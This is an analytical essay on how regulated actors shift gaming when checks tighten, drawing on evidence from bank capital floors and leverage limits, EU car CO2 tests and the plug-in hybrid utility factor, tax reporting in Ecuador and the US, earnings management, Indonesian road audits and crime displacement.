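A minimum on one parameter checks only one class of assumption, and it affects only values below the minimum. If the minimum default probability is 0.05%, it doesn't change a loan that a bank rates at 0.06%, which was the average reported figure in the German group where 0.53% of loans defaulted. A higher minimum would catch more understatement, but it would also require too much capital for loans that really are that safe. The ban on modeling losses goes further because it stops banks from choosing the loss estimate at all. It could also provide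 the before-and-after comparison that the German data lack, if researchers can see whether banks lower their default probability estimates on the affected loans once they can no longer estimate the losses.

The package's output floor works differently, since it limits the final figure whatever the assumptions behind it. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its model and once with the regulator's standardized weights. It may not report less than 72.5% of the standardized figure. Take a bank with a standardized figure of 100 and a model figure of 60:

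| | Standardized figure | Model figure | 72.5% floor | Figure that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| The bank shaves its model | 100 | 50 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| The bank lowers its standardized figure | 90 | 60 | 65.25 | 65.25 |
| The bank lowers it further | 80 | 60 | 58 | 60 |

Once the floor binds, the bank gains nothing by lowering its model's figure from 60 to 50, whichever assumptions it changes, including any the supervisor has never thought about. It gains instead by lowering the standardized figure, because each point removed there lowers the figure that counts by 0.725. This works until the standardized figure reaches about 82.8, when the floor falls to 60 (72.5% of 82.8) and the model's figure binds again.

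How much the bank recovers depends on whether it can lower its standardized figure without lowering its risk. Suppose the bank's model would have produced 75 without gaming, and gaming lowered that to 60. The floor takes away 12.5 of the 15 points gained. If the bank then finds a permitted way to cut its standardized figure from 100 to 90 with the same loans, it gets back 7.25 of those 12.5 points, a displacement ratio of 0.58.

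The standardized method still gives a bank some choices, though fewer than a model does. The bank can use outside credit ratings for companies that have them, and can count collateral to reduce the capital requirement on a loan. It might therefore encourage a company to get a rating only when it expects a good one, or look for collateral that counts for more under the rules than it would sell for. These possibilities follow from the rules, and the German study does not cover them.

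The floor does not prevent gaming that stays above it. If a bank's model gives 90 under honest assumptions and its standardized figure is 100, the bank can still skew those assumptions to report as little as 72.5.

A binding floor also brings back the old problem with flat charges. For example, a bank's model might give risk weights of 30% and 110% to two companies without credit ratings. The standardized weight is 100% for both, so when the floor binds, an unsecured loan to either one adds 72.5% of its amount to the bank's risk-weighted assets. The riskier loan pays more interest but no longer requires more capital, so the bank has less reason to game its model and more reason to shift toward riskier loans.

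### A rule that ignores the model

Regulators have tried a purer version of this idea, the leverage ratio, which requires capital equal to a fixed share of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. If the share is 3%, a bank needs $30 million of capital for $1 billion of government bonds and the same for $1 billion of risky corporate bonds. The calculation uses no assumptions about defaults or losses, so a bank cannot lower the requirement by gaming them. It can only reduce its exposures or take more risk to earn more on them.

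*Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) describes how American regulators turned to leverage limits twice, first in 1981. By 1987 Federal Reserve chair Paul Volcker was telling Congress that treating all assets alike had encouraged some banks to hold fewer safe ones, and regulators soon introduced capital requirements based on risk. After the 2008 crisis, they brought back a leverage limit for the largest banks, partly because of evidence that banks with internal models had been exaggerating the strength of their capital. This history fits Kane's cycle of rule, avoidance and new rule fairly well.

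Choi and colleagues tested whether the new limit pushed banks into riskier assets by comparing the 15 banks it covered with the 18 next-largest banks. Average yields on the two groups' securities had been falling in parallel before September 2014, when regulators settled how banks must measure their exposures, which determined how tight the limit would be. From then on, yields at the covered banks rose by about 0.43 percentage points relative to the others. The shift began more than three years before the limit took effect in 2018.

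A bank can raise its average yield just by selling safe bonds, so Choi and colleagues tracked individual securities. They found that the covered banks closest to the limit had also bought riskier ones, increasing their holdings of high-yield securities by about 8% relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no similar shift in loans, perhaps because a bank can buy a bond faster than it can find a new borrower.

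The limit covered only the largest banks, so anything else that affected only those banks after 2014 could distort the comparison. When Choi and colleagues allowed the effect of bank size to change over time, one of their measures, the average risk weight on securities, no longer showed a rise. The result for holdings of individual high-yield securities remained, but they could find yields for only about 40% of the securities by value.

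The covered banks closest to the limit also raised their capital, by about 1.3% of their assets, which tends to make a bank safer. Choi and colleagues conclude that overall risk did not increase, but their measures gave mixed results. The price of insurance against default rose at the covered banks relative to the comparison group, and so did an options-based measure of the chance that a bank's share price would halve. A measure based on the banks' accounts and two measures of share-price volatility did not change significantly for the covered banks as a group, though one of the volatility measures fell at the banks closest to the limit.

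Evidence from Britain is more favorable to the leverage ratio. In *Leverage ratio, risk-based capital requirements, and risk-taking in the United Kingdom*, Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena (2024) compared British banks under the rule with similar banks outside it. Their theory predicted a shift toward riskier assets, partly offset by lower borrowing, but they found no increase in asset risk and slightly lower leverage. The price of insurance against default by the covered banks also fell relative to the price for the other banks, especially during the COVID-19 crisis.

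A study of banks in the European Union reached a conclusion between the two. According to the abstract in Finadium's *ECB working paper*, a leverage ratio gives the banks it constrains a reason to take more risk, but the extra capital should more than offset that risk, and the data were consistent with this.

The results may differ because the rule constrained some banks more than others. At the end of 2013, six of the 15 American banks had less capital than the new limit would require, and a bank well above the requirement has little reason to rearrange its assets. But the American data only partly support this explanation. It was mainly the banks closest to the limit that bought high-yield securities, but average yields rose about as much at the covered banks with more room.

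Even the American result supports displacement less than it appears to, because the banks changed their portfolios rather than an assumption about them. Anyone can see the added risk in the bonds' yields. The result does show how quickly some banks find a substitute when a rule makes one option more expensive.

Most of the banking evidence is indirect in this way. The leverage studies are about movement between assets, and the output floor gives banks a reason to move from one rule's calculation to another's. Of the studies discussed here, only the German comparison of foundation and advanced loans bears on movement between parameters inside a model, and it is descriptive. The evidence is consistent with gaming that moves between assumptions, but also with banks distorting each parameter as far as they can get away with, whatever supervisors do about the others.

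### Faster approval with a cap on the gain

The ECB's latest change gives banks more freedom to change their models but less immediate reward for doing so. Until now, a bank had to wait for the ECB's approval, often after an on-site investigation, before making a material change to a credit-risk model. The ECB (2026) announced in March that from 1 October 2026 a bank could start using the changed model shortly after submitting a complete application, if its own internal control staff credibly confirmed that the model met the rules.

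If the change lowers the bank's risk weights, a floor limits the benefit. For a material change to an existing model, the floor is 98% of the current risk weights. When a bank extends a model to new portfolios or entities, the floor is 100%, so the bank gains nothing at first. The ECB removes the floor only after it has examined the new model on site.

Suppose a bank's current model produces risk-weighted assets of €10 billion, and a revised version would produce €8.5 billion. The bank can adopt the revised version but must count at least €9.8 billion until the ECB has investigated. Its risk-weighted assets therefore fall by €200 million at first instead of €1.5 billion. An honest bank whose loans have become safer has to wait just as long for the rest of the reduction as a bank that is gaming its model.

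Like the output floor, this cap applies whichever assumption the bank has changed. A bank that makes a favorable choice in a class of assumptions that supervisors don't usually examine can gain at most 2% from it before an investigation. The cap therefore delays a gain from gaming, but the bank loses that gain only if the investigators find the choice.

The cap also leaves out changes too small to count as material, which banks only have to report. On the day of the ECB's announcement, the European Banking Authority, which drafts technical standards for EU banks, published new criteria that substantially reduce the number of changes that count as material. The Authority had noted that the volume of material changes was straining supervisors, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026). The new criteria rely more on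 numerical thresholds, which raises the problem of many small distortions described in the previous section. A bank might split a flattering revision into several changes that each stay below the threshold. Whether that works will depend on how strictly supervisors add up related changes.

In return, the new procedure frees some of the ECB inspectors' time. The ECB carried out 74 on-site model investigations in 2025, and banks' own requests for approval triggered more than 90% of them, so the banks largely decided which models the inspectors saw. The ECB now plans to send inspectors where it sees more risk, for example to models whose results stand out from those of other banks. Inspectors can identify such a model without knowing in advance which of its assumptions the bank has distorted.

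## What did carmakers do when the official test cycle changed?

Unlike most of the banking evidence, the evidence on European car emissions covers a check that changed on a known date. In September 2017 the European Union began replacing its laboratory test for carbon dioxide (CO2) with a stricter one, and until 2020 newly registered cars had a value from each test. The new test removed most of the understatement for ordinary cars, and only a modest part of it has returned. However, the changeover also gave carmakers a reason to declare values that were too high, and nobody checked for this. The official values of plug-in hybrids are still far too low because they depend on a generous assumption, and the cars emit about five times as much on the road.

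### The laboratory test as a model

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a government authority has to certify it, a process called type approval. To measure CO2 emissions, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a prescribed pattern of speeds, and the result is used to represent the car's emissions on the road. In this case, the carmaker is the author and the approval authority is the auditor.

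A lot of money depends on the test result, because the EU limits the average official CO2 emissions of the new cars each carmaker sells in a year. The fine is €95 per car for every gram per kilometer over the limit. LeRaffl (2026) calculates in *Good on Paper* that a carmaker that sells a million cars and exceeds its limit by 5 grams per kilometer owes €475 million.

The laboratory's rollers have to imitate the resistance a car meets on the road. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the usual method. The carmaker takes the car to 130 km/h on a test track, lets it coast, and times how quickly it slows down. The laboratory then sets the rollers to resist by the same amount. If the carmaker chooses a smooth track and tires that roll easily, the measured resistance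 is lower, and so is the official CO2 figure.

Other settings work the same way. A lighter test car needs less energy, a warm engine burns less fuel, and a car that starts with a full battery can draw on it instead of burning fuel. Each permitted setting is in effect an assumption about how people use their cars. (Volkswagen's software, which recognized a test and ran the full pollution controls only then, was illegal, so it was fraud and not gaming.)

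The old test, the New European Driving Cycle, dated from the 1970s and allowed a lot of leeway. According to Suarez and colleagues, carmakers could measure road resistance in ideal conditions and test a car at less than it really weighed with only a driver inside. They could also apply one car's result to similar versions that emitted up to 4% more.

Its replacement, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure, has a longer and more varied driving pattern. The test weight includes optional equipment and part of the car's maximum load. The laboratory adjusts the result to 14°C, the average European temperature, and corrects for energy that the battery gained or lost. The carmaker calculates a separate value for each car from tests of the versions in its family that use the most and least energy. The reform therefore tightened several classes of assumption at once, in line with the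 pricing rule.

### How far official values were from the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, has tracked the gap between official and real emissions for years. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) uses data from a German website where drivers record how much fuel they buy and how far they drive. Burning a liter of fuel releases a known amount of CO2, so these records show what a car emits on the road. The paper matches about 162,600 combustion and hybrid cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, with their official CO2 values.

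For cars built in 2018, road emissions were 32.7% above the official value under the old test and 7.7% above it under the new one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1%. Older estimates of around 40% for the old test come from different data, so they should not be combined with these figures.

When the gap between official and road emissions grows, official figures overstate real progress. Between 2018 and 2022, official values under the new test fell by 7.3% and road emissions by 2.3%, so a little under a third of the official reduction occurred on the road. The overstatement was larger under the old test, where official values fell by 11.4% from 2009 to 2019 while road emissions fell by 2.0%, about a sixth as much. The gap under the old test widened from less than 10% in 2001 to a peak of 37% in 2016.

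The exact size of the recent growth is uncertain. The series has about 15,200 new-test cars for 2018 but only about 2,700 for 2022, and an earlier study of just 526 cars put the 2018 gap at 14%. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a newer paper with the same main title, recalculated the series from a later copy of the website's records and found a gap of about 8% in 2018 and 12% in 2023, with no further growth in 2024.

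Much more data comes from devices that new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have had to carry since 2021. These record all the fuel a car burns and the distance it travels. Garages read them during repairs and inspections if the owner agrees, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. The European Environment Agency's latest release covers 9.9 million cars and vans. Díaz and colleagues analyzed an earlier release with 7.8 million usable car records. The gap was 18% for combustion and hybrid cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, though the records cover only about 13% of the 2023 cars.

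The devices probably show a larger gap than the website because they include company cars. Companies buy around 60% of new cars in Europe, and an earlier study found that the gap for company cars was about 8 percentage points larger than for private ones. The website's users are mostly private owners who care enough about their fuel use to record it. But both sources show that the gap grew slowly between 2021 and 2023.

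### Declaring too much

The carmaker declares the official value after the test. This value cannot be lower than the measured one, but it can be higher by any amount. Regulators had seen no need for an upper limit, since carmakers normally want the lowest number they can get.

The changeover reversed that incentive. The EU had promised that the new test would not make existing targets harder to meet, so it had to convert each carmaker's target from the old test to the new one. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, a 2018 article by Peter Kasten of the German research institute, gives the formula:

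new-test target for 2021 = old-test target for 2020 × (average new-test value in 2020 ÷ average old-test value in 2020)

Suppose a carmaker's old-test target is 95 grams per kilometer and its cars average exactly that. In the new test, the same cars measure 115. The carmaker's 2021 target will equal the new-test figure it declares. If it declares 120.5 instead of 115, it can declare 115 for the same cars the next year and beat the target by 5.5 grams.

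Carmakers had very little to lose by declaring the higher value in 2020. Until the end of that year, the EU judged them by their old-test values, which most could obtain from a computer simulation. The simulation used the measurements from the new test, not the declared value, so a carmaker could report a low figure under the old test and a high figure under the new one. The main drawback was that some countries had begun to base car taxes on the new-test value. Kasten expected most carmakers to declare higher values, because any that did not would face tougher targets than its competitors.

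The Commission was already finding signs of this in 2018. That July, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported on a Joint Research Centre study of 114 sets of test data. Carmakers had declared values that were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and up to 13% higher. The study warned of a "clear risk" that carmakers would inflate their 2020 values, which would weaken the targets for 2025 and 2030.

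The Commission also suspected that carmakers were raising the measured emissions. Its industry and climate commissioners sent their evidence to the governments and members of parliament negotiating the new targets, according to Transport & Environment's *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*. Another article by the campaign group, *Documents reveal*, reports that carmakers had switched off the system that stops the engine when the car stands still, changed the gear-shifting pattern, and started tests with an empty battery, so that the engine burned extra fuel to charge it. The French manufacturer PSA replied that there was "no cheating" at the company, as AFP's *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018) reported.

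Suarez and colleagues later examined the 2020 cars and found that declared values averaged 4.8% above measured ones. They say carmakers have an innocent reason to leave some margin, because authorities also test cars from the production line, and small variations between cars could otherwise make some fail.

That reason probably does not explain the whole 4.8%. Hyundai and Kia had average margins below 2%, while Seat and Ford's German company averaged more than 6%. Some carmakers may have had less consistent production, but it is hard to see why they would need three times the margin. However, the average margin barely rose between the 2018 sample and 2020, the year that counted. This weakens the case that carmakers deliberately raised their margins in 2020. It doesn't clear them, because the conversion rules had been public since the summer of 2017 and carmakers may already have been responding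 to them in 2018.

In 2019, EU lawmakers closed part of the loophole by basing the targets from 2025 onward on measured values, but they left the 2021–2024 targets based on declared ones. The 2025 target for cars is 93.6 grams per kilometer. With declared values it would have been about 98, judging by the average ratios that Suarez and colleagues report. The 2021–2024 targets were therefore nearly 5% looser than they would have been with measured values.

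The correction does not address inflated measurements. A carmaker that responded by running less efficient tests in 2020 would still have raised its later targets, and comparing declared with measured values could not reveal this. That would be displacement in the strict sense, but there is no evidence on whether it happened.

The high declarations fit the definition less well. Carmakers did move to a choice that nobody checked, but they did so because the conversion formula created a new reward, not because the test was stricter. They would not have had that reason if the regulator had changed the test but set the new targets independently of the carmakers' own figures.

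### Was the growing gap gaming?

The rise from 7.7% to 14.1% after 2018 looks like carmakers learning to game the new test as they had the old one. If gaming explains the whole rise, they recovered 6.4 of the 25 percentage points they lost in the changeover, a displacement ratio of about 0.26.

The new test raised official values by about 21%, but the EU raised the targets in the same proportion. A carmaker that had relied on an unrealistic test weight lost that advantage but got a looser target in return, so it did not need to recover the loss, although the figure above assumes that it did. Any later gaming is therefore better explained by pressure from upcoming tighter targets than by the loss of old tricks.

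The high declarations may also account for much of the growth in the gap between declared and road emissions. Suppose a car measures 100 grams in the laboratory and emits 112.5 on the road. If its maker declares 104.5, the gap is 7.7%. If the maker later declares 100, the gap rises to 12.5%, even though the car and its driver are the same. This example uses the average margin from the 2018 study, so dropping the margin could alone explain about three-quarters of the increase to 14.1%. That is an upper estimate, because carmakers still need some margin for production tests. Carmakers had to report each car's measured value only for 2020, so the registration data can't show whether the margin shrank afterward.

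The same arithmetic makes the new test look slightly less successful. If carmakers had declared exactly what they measured in 2018, the gap would have been closer to 12.5% than to 7.7%. That is still far below the old test's 33%, and most of the improvement has lasted. The new test also ended a bias in favor of diesel cars, whose gap was much larger than that of gasoline cars under the old test and is now similar to it.

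Changes in driving seem to explain little of the growth. The pandemic changed how much people drove, but German household surveys showed no significant effect on average fuel consumption. The shift from diesel to gasoline also explains little, because the two fuels now have similar gaps. Other changes in the mix of cars and drivers, such as a rise in the share of company cars, are harder to rule out.

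Differences between brands give some reason to suspect that carmakers contributed to the gap. In the on-board data for 2021–2023, Toyota's combustion and hybrid cars had an average gap of about 9%, compared with 26% for Renault's and Fiat's. The gap grew for most brands but not for Toyota, Suzuki, Ford or Hyundai. If the cause were that all Europeans had begun to drive faster, it would probably have grown for nearly every brand. But Toyota buyers may drive differently from Fiat buyers, and some technologies save more fuel in a laboratory than on a highway even if nobody intended that. For ordinary cars, the evidence is compatible with a modest amount of new gaming but does not establish it.

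### Pollution outside the on-road test

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added a test on real roads for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, so carmakers can no longer pass on laboratory results alone. The EU also made checks on cars already in use mandatory and gave the Commission power to test cars and impose penalties, as the European Court of Auditors describes in a briefing.

However, the on-road test applies only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving conditions. If the displacement claim is right, we would expect carmakers to keep emissions low inside those ranges and let them rise outside, for instance by turning down a pollution control in severe cold to protect the engine.

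Regulators anticipated this and have required carmakers since 2016 to declare any change in the pollution controls that may occur outside the test's conditions. The Joint Research Centre (2023) reported that it had found no evidence of an illegal defeat device since 2020. This is evidence against fraud, but it provides little evidence about gaming, because a carmaker that declares a weaker setting is not hiding it. Measuring the displacement would require testing the same cars just inside and just outside the limits. A jump in emissions at the boundary would be strong evidence of displacement if it were larger than the cold or the altitude alone could cause.

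### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery that the owner charges from a socket, or on a combustion engine. The laboratory can measure its emissions in both modes, but not how often an owner will plug it in. Regulators therefore assume a share of driving on the battery, called the utility factor. With that share written as U, the official value is:

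U × emissions in battery mode + (1 − U) × emissions in engine mode

Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 grams per kilometer in engine mode.

| Share of driving on the battery | CO2, grams per kilometer |
|---|---|
| 90% | 16 |
| 85% | 24 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 25% | 120 |

If regulators assume that a plug-in hybrid does 85% of its driving on electricity and the owner manages only 25%, the car emits five times its official value, even if the laboratory measured both modes perfectly. When the assumed share is high, small changes to it also have a large effect. Raising it from 85% to 90% cuts the official value by a third.

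Real cars show a gap of about this size. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted on average 265% more than their official values, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more, or about five times the official value. They attribute the gap mainly to an overestimate of electric driving. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* (September 2026) uses newer EU data and puts the average at six times the official value. For plug-in hybrids from 2024, LeRaffl gives official emissions of 24 grams and real-world emissions of 145 grams.

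The gap can widen even as cars get cleaner, because the assumed share rises with the distance a car can travel on its battery. If a larger battery raised the assumed share for the car in the example from 85% to 90% and the owner's actual share from 25% to 30%, road emissions would fall from 120 grams to 112. But the official value would fall from 24 to 16, so the car would emit seven times its official value instead of five. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of gaming, though it does show how little a buyer can learn from the official value.

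A carmaker that applies the utility factor is not gaming its model by the definition used here, because it does not choose the factor, but it does choose which cars to build and sell. If one in ten of its cars is the plug-in hybrid in the example, the factor lowers its official fleet average by 9.6 grams compared with actual use. A carmaker that would otherwise miss its target by that much avoids €912 in fines for every car it sells, including those that are not plug-in hybrids. Similarly, a bank that buys riskier bonds under a leverage limit is changing its portfolio to suit a rule that measures risk badly.

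Some brands rely on plug-in hybrids much more than others. They made up 35% of Volvo's registrations in 2023. Díaz and colleagues found that Volvo's average gap over the three years was about 16% without plug-in hybrids and 163% with them, compared with 18% and 47% for all brands together. Mercedes had the largest gap for plug-in hybrids alone, which grew from 329% in 2021 to 614% in 2023. It also sold nearly all of the diesel plug-in hybrids, which had a larger gap than gasoline ones. These figures don't show whether Mercedes designed its cars around the formula or whether its customers just charge them less.

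The assumption also matters for the climate targets. Official emissions from new cars in the EU fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 15%. Among cars with tailpipe emissions, the official decline was 16% and the estimated decline on the road was 1%. Almost all the real progress came from electric car sales, but carmakers could also count plug-in hybrids toward their targets as if owners drove them mostly on electricity.

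### The correction and the freeze

The EU planned to lower the assumed share in two steps. The first took effect in 2025 for new plug-in hybrids and was due in 2026 for existing models, according to Transport & Environment. The second was to apply to newly approved models from 29 November 2026.

In a March 2026 letter to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), carmakers and their suppliers asked the Commission not to go ahead. On 28 November, a day before the second correction was due, the Commission proposed to postpone it until January 2030 for plug-in hybrids that can travel at least 80 kilometers on the battery. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that the change would apply retroactively from 29 November. The Commission says it wants continuity in how the values are calculated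 and less paperwork for carmakers. From 2030 it would regularly update the utility factor with data from real driving.

A committee of EU member states is due to vote on the proposal on 8 December 2026, according to LeRaffl. If it passes, plug-in hybrids with an electric range below 80 kilometers will still get the stricter calculation, which gives carmakers a reason to build cars that just reach that range. This would be only partly gaming, because a larger battery could reduce emissions if owners charge it. But the official value would improve whether they charged it or not.

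Lobbying for a lenient assumption is legal and, in this case, fairly open. It differs from the displacement described so far, in which an author looks for a choice that the auditor has overlooked. The Commission has had on-board data from plug-in hybrids for several years and had already decided to lower the assumed share. Better detection would not have helped, because the Commission knew the assumption was wrong and still proposed to keep it for another three years.

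## How much of the gaming moves, where it has been measured?

Bank and car data rarely show what an author would have reported under other assumptions, so the displacement ratios so far have been rough or invented. Tax returns are more useful because a business states its revenue and costs on the same form, in dollars. If the tax office starts to check one, a researcher can see what happens to both.

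The displacement ratio compares what the author recovers elsewhere with what the check took away, so both figures are necessary to calculate it. It can be negative if gaming also falls where nobody was checking. In the best-measured case, from Ecuador, most firms ignored the check, and the rest largely got around it. A researcher who saw only revenue would have concluded that the check worked almost perfectly on the firms that responded. One who saw only tax payments would have found almost no effect, and could not have told whether firms had ignored the check or got around it.

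### When both entries feed the same total

An Ecuadorian firm must list each supplier and the amount it paid them to deduct its purchases. The tax authority can add up the purchases a firm's customers report, combine this with card, customs and bank records, and work out the firm's minimum revenue. In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 firms whose returns for 2008 to 2010 showed less revenue than this minimum and asked them to file corrected returns. More than half of the gaps were larger than $50,000.

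Carrillo and colleagues compared the firms' returns before and after the emails and found that only 19% of firms had filed a correction in the first round, 11% in the second and 16% in the third. Some emails never arrived, but most firms seem to have ignored them. The authority could prosecute a firm for not responding only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was expensive. Firms that got no email hardly ever corrected old returns, so the emails almost certainly caused the corrections. The tax years were already over, so firms could change only what they reported, not what they had done.

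In the second and third rounds, the email stated how much revenue the authority had found. Firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents per dollar of the gap, and more than a third of the firms that responded reported exactly the figure in the email. But across all three rounds, firms raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added. A dollar of detected revenue therefore added less than four cents to taxable profit.

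The ratio is slightly lower when measured in tax. The average firm that responded added about $86,000 of revenue and $80,000 of costs. If all of the extra revenue had been taxable profit, the firm would have owed about $18,300 more. It actually owed $1,851 more, so it avoided about 90% of the extra tax.

Costs were easier to adjust because the authority's records of them were incomplete, so it could not use them to prove that a firm had claimed too much. An inspector had to audit the firm in person to disprove a cost, and the authority had sent emails to avoid that expense. Accordingly, firms added to administrative costs, such as legal and consulting fees, more often than to production costs, and they changed the line "Other Administrative Costs" most often.

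Honest mistakes seem unlikely to explain all of these changes, though some firms might have forgotten a batch of sales, and they would probably then have forgotten the costs of those sales too. Of the firms that raised their revenue, 38% had originally reported none, which is hard to do by accident. If the others had forgotten real sales, those sales should have been about as profitable as the ones they did report, but Carrillo and colleagues found no such relationship.

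The possibility that some of the added costs were real is harder to rule out. Firms in Ecuador sometimes hide both revenue and costs to look small, and 26% of all returns claimed lower costs than other parties' records showed. If such a firm has to admit its sales, it may start to claim its true costs as well. Its tax bill stays the same, but its return becomes more accurate. So 0.96 measures how much of their advantage firms recovered, not how many costs they invented, though Carrillo and colleagues think at least some of the costs were fake.

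The United States made a similar change in 2011, when card processors and payment companies such as PayPal began to report the payments each business received through them to the tax authority on a new form, the 1099-K. Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017) studied the tax returns of all American sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012 in *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* They expected the form to matter most to owners who had been hiding sales and would now report only what the form showed. About one recipient in ten reported receipts within 5% of the amount on the form. Many of these were nail and beauty salons, which probably also take a lot of cash.

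Slemrod and colleagues compared these businesses with others whose card takings made up less than half of their reported receipts. Among businesses that matched the form exactly, receipts rose by about 20% in 2011 and expenses by about 17%, relative to the comparison group. (Their summary gives 24% and 13%.) Net income hardly changed. Of the many expense types they examined, only "other expenses" grew as a share of the total.

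These percentages give only a rough ratio of added deductions to added receipts. In 2010 the average business that later matched the form exactly had receipts of about $59,700 and deductions of about $50,500. If its receipts rose by 20% and its deductions by 17%, the added deductions offset about 70% of the added receipts. The other pair of estimates gives 46%. The group's actual increases from 2010 to 2011 give 92%, but these include ordinary growth, in which an honest business spends more as it sells more. The form may also have led honest owners to claim more expenses, because it counts sales tax and refunded purchases as receipts, which the owner then has to subtract somewhere. Slemrod and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the increase, since many of the businesses were in trades where such adjustments should be uncommon.

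### When the substitute is a different kind of act

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which made executives certify their companies' accounts and raised the penalties for false ones. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2004) examines how companies made their profits look better before and after the Act.

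A company can raise its reported profit through its accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more of its customers will pay their bills. Accountants call this accrual-based earnings management. Of the practices in these studies, it is the most similar to a bank's choice of default rates, because the manager picks an assumption from a range that an auditor might accept. A company can also raise profit by changing the business itself, for example by postponing research or by offering discounts in December that bring forward next year's sales. This is called real earnings management, and an auditor has little to object to because the company did spend less or sell more that year.

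Cohen and colleagues found that accrual-based earnings management rose steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and then fell significantly, while real earnings management declined before the Act and rose significantly after it. Companies that only just reached an important profit target showed the same switch. Displacement should be easiest to see in these companies, because a company about to miss its target has the strongest reason to find another way of reaching it.

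A later paper, *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, disputes this result. It found that both accrual-based and real earnings management fell soon after the new regulations. Accrual-based management later returned to its old level, but real earnings management stayed lower. If that is right, the regulations reduced accrual-based management only temporarily and did not shift it into real earnings management.

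Company accounts do not show either kind of earnings management directly, so researchers have to estimate what a company's accruals and spending would normally have been and treat the difference from the actual figures as management. Accrual-based management was also unusually high just before the Act, when executives were getting more of their pay in shares and options, so some of the later fall could have happened without any new law. Even the direction of the change is therefore in dispute, and the evidence does not support a figure for the ratio.

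If companies did switch, the ratio would also understate the harm. An optimistic estimate of unpaid bills misleads investors but does not change the business itself, whereas canceling a research project may cost the company money for years. Strictly, the switch is not gaming as defined here, because the company changes its conduct and not an assumption. Some American banks did something similar when they bought riskier bonds under the leverage limit.

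An experiment in Indonesia gives much firmer evidence that a check caused a change. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. In randomly chosen areas, villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly examine their project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%. After construction, engineers dug samples from each road to estimate how much material it contained, and the team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost. The missing money was the difference between that estimate and what the village claimed to have spent.

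The audits cut missing spending on the roads from 27.7% to 19.2%. Without audits, officials overstated how much sand, rock and labor they bought but not what they paid per unit, probably because anyone can find out those prices. When the threat of an audit made it riskier to inflate quantities, officials did not start to inflate prices instead.

But village officials who expected an audit did hire more relatives. The auditors examined the accounts and the road, not the list of workers. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of all surveyed households had someone working on the road. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a research network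 that specializes in randomized trials, describes this as a shift to a form of corruption that audits have more trouble detecting. Olken calls the evidence suggestive, and an official who expects an audit might hire relatives because he trusts them to work hard. But the audits did not significantly increase the hiring of villagers with many social ties, whom officials could presumably also have trusted, and relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs.

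Missing money and jobs for relatives are measured in different units, but his figures allow a rough comparison. About 30% of the people surveyed were related to a village official and 6% to the project's head. If the people surveyed were typical, the extra hiring moved about a tenth of the jobs to relatives. Unskilled labor accounted for a fifth of spending on the roads, so wages worth about 2% of spending shifted to relatives, while the audits cut missing money by 8.5% of spending. The relatives' gain was therefore about a quarter of the reduction in missing money if the whole wage counts as a gain, and less if they actually worked for it.

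In the same experiment, Olken unintentionally tested a check on only one kind of spending, labor. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had used the money. More villagers came, and missing labor spending fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, apparently because workers wanted the wages that officials had claimed in their names. Nobody had an equally strong reason to ask about materials such as gravel, and missing spending on materials rose by about one percentage point or less. Given the shares of labor and materials in the budget, this would mean that officials recovered about 10 to 25 percent of what they lost on labor. But the estimate for materials is so imprecise that they could have recovered all of it.

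### Why crime did not move to the next street

*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) tested whether policing that concentrates on a few high-crime streets only pushes crime to nearby streets, as critics have long argued. The researchers chose two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one known for prostitution and the other for drugs and violence, and the police sent large numbers of officers to both. The surrounding blocks got no extra policing, and officers who made an arrest there had to justify it. Trained observers watched individual blocks for 20 minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times in all.

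In the first month, visible prostitution in the targeted area fell by almost 70%. After adjusting for citywide trends, it also fell in the surrounding blocks, by 63% in the nearest ones and 55% slightly farther out. Drug activity in the other area fell by 55% in the first month. It also fell nearby, though not by a statistically significant amount at the usual level. Criminologists call a decline in nearby areas a diffusion of benefits, and it corresponds to a displacement ratio below zero. The study had no comparison neighborhoods, so some of the decline could have had other causes, but a large shift to the next street would have been hard to miss.

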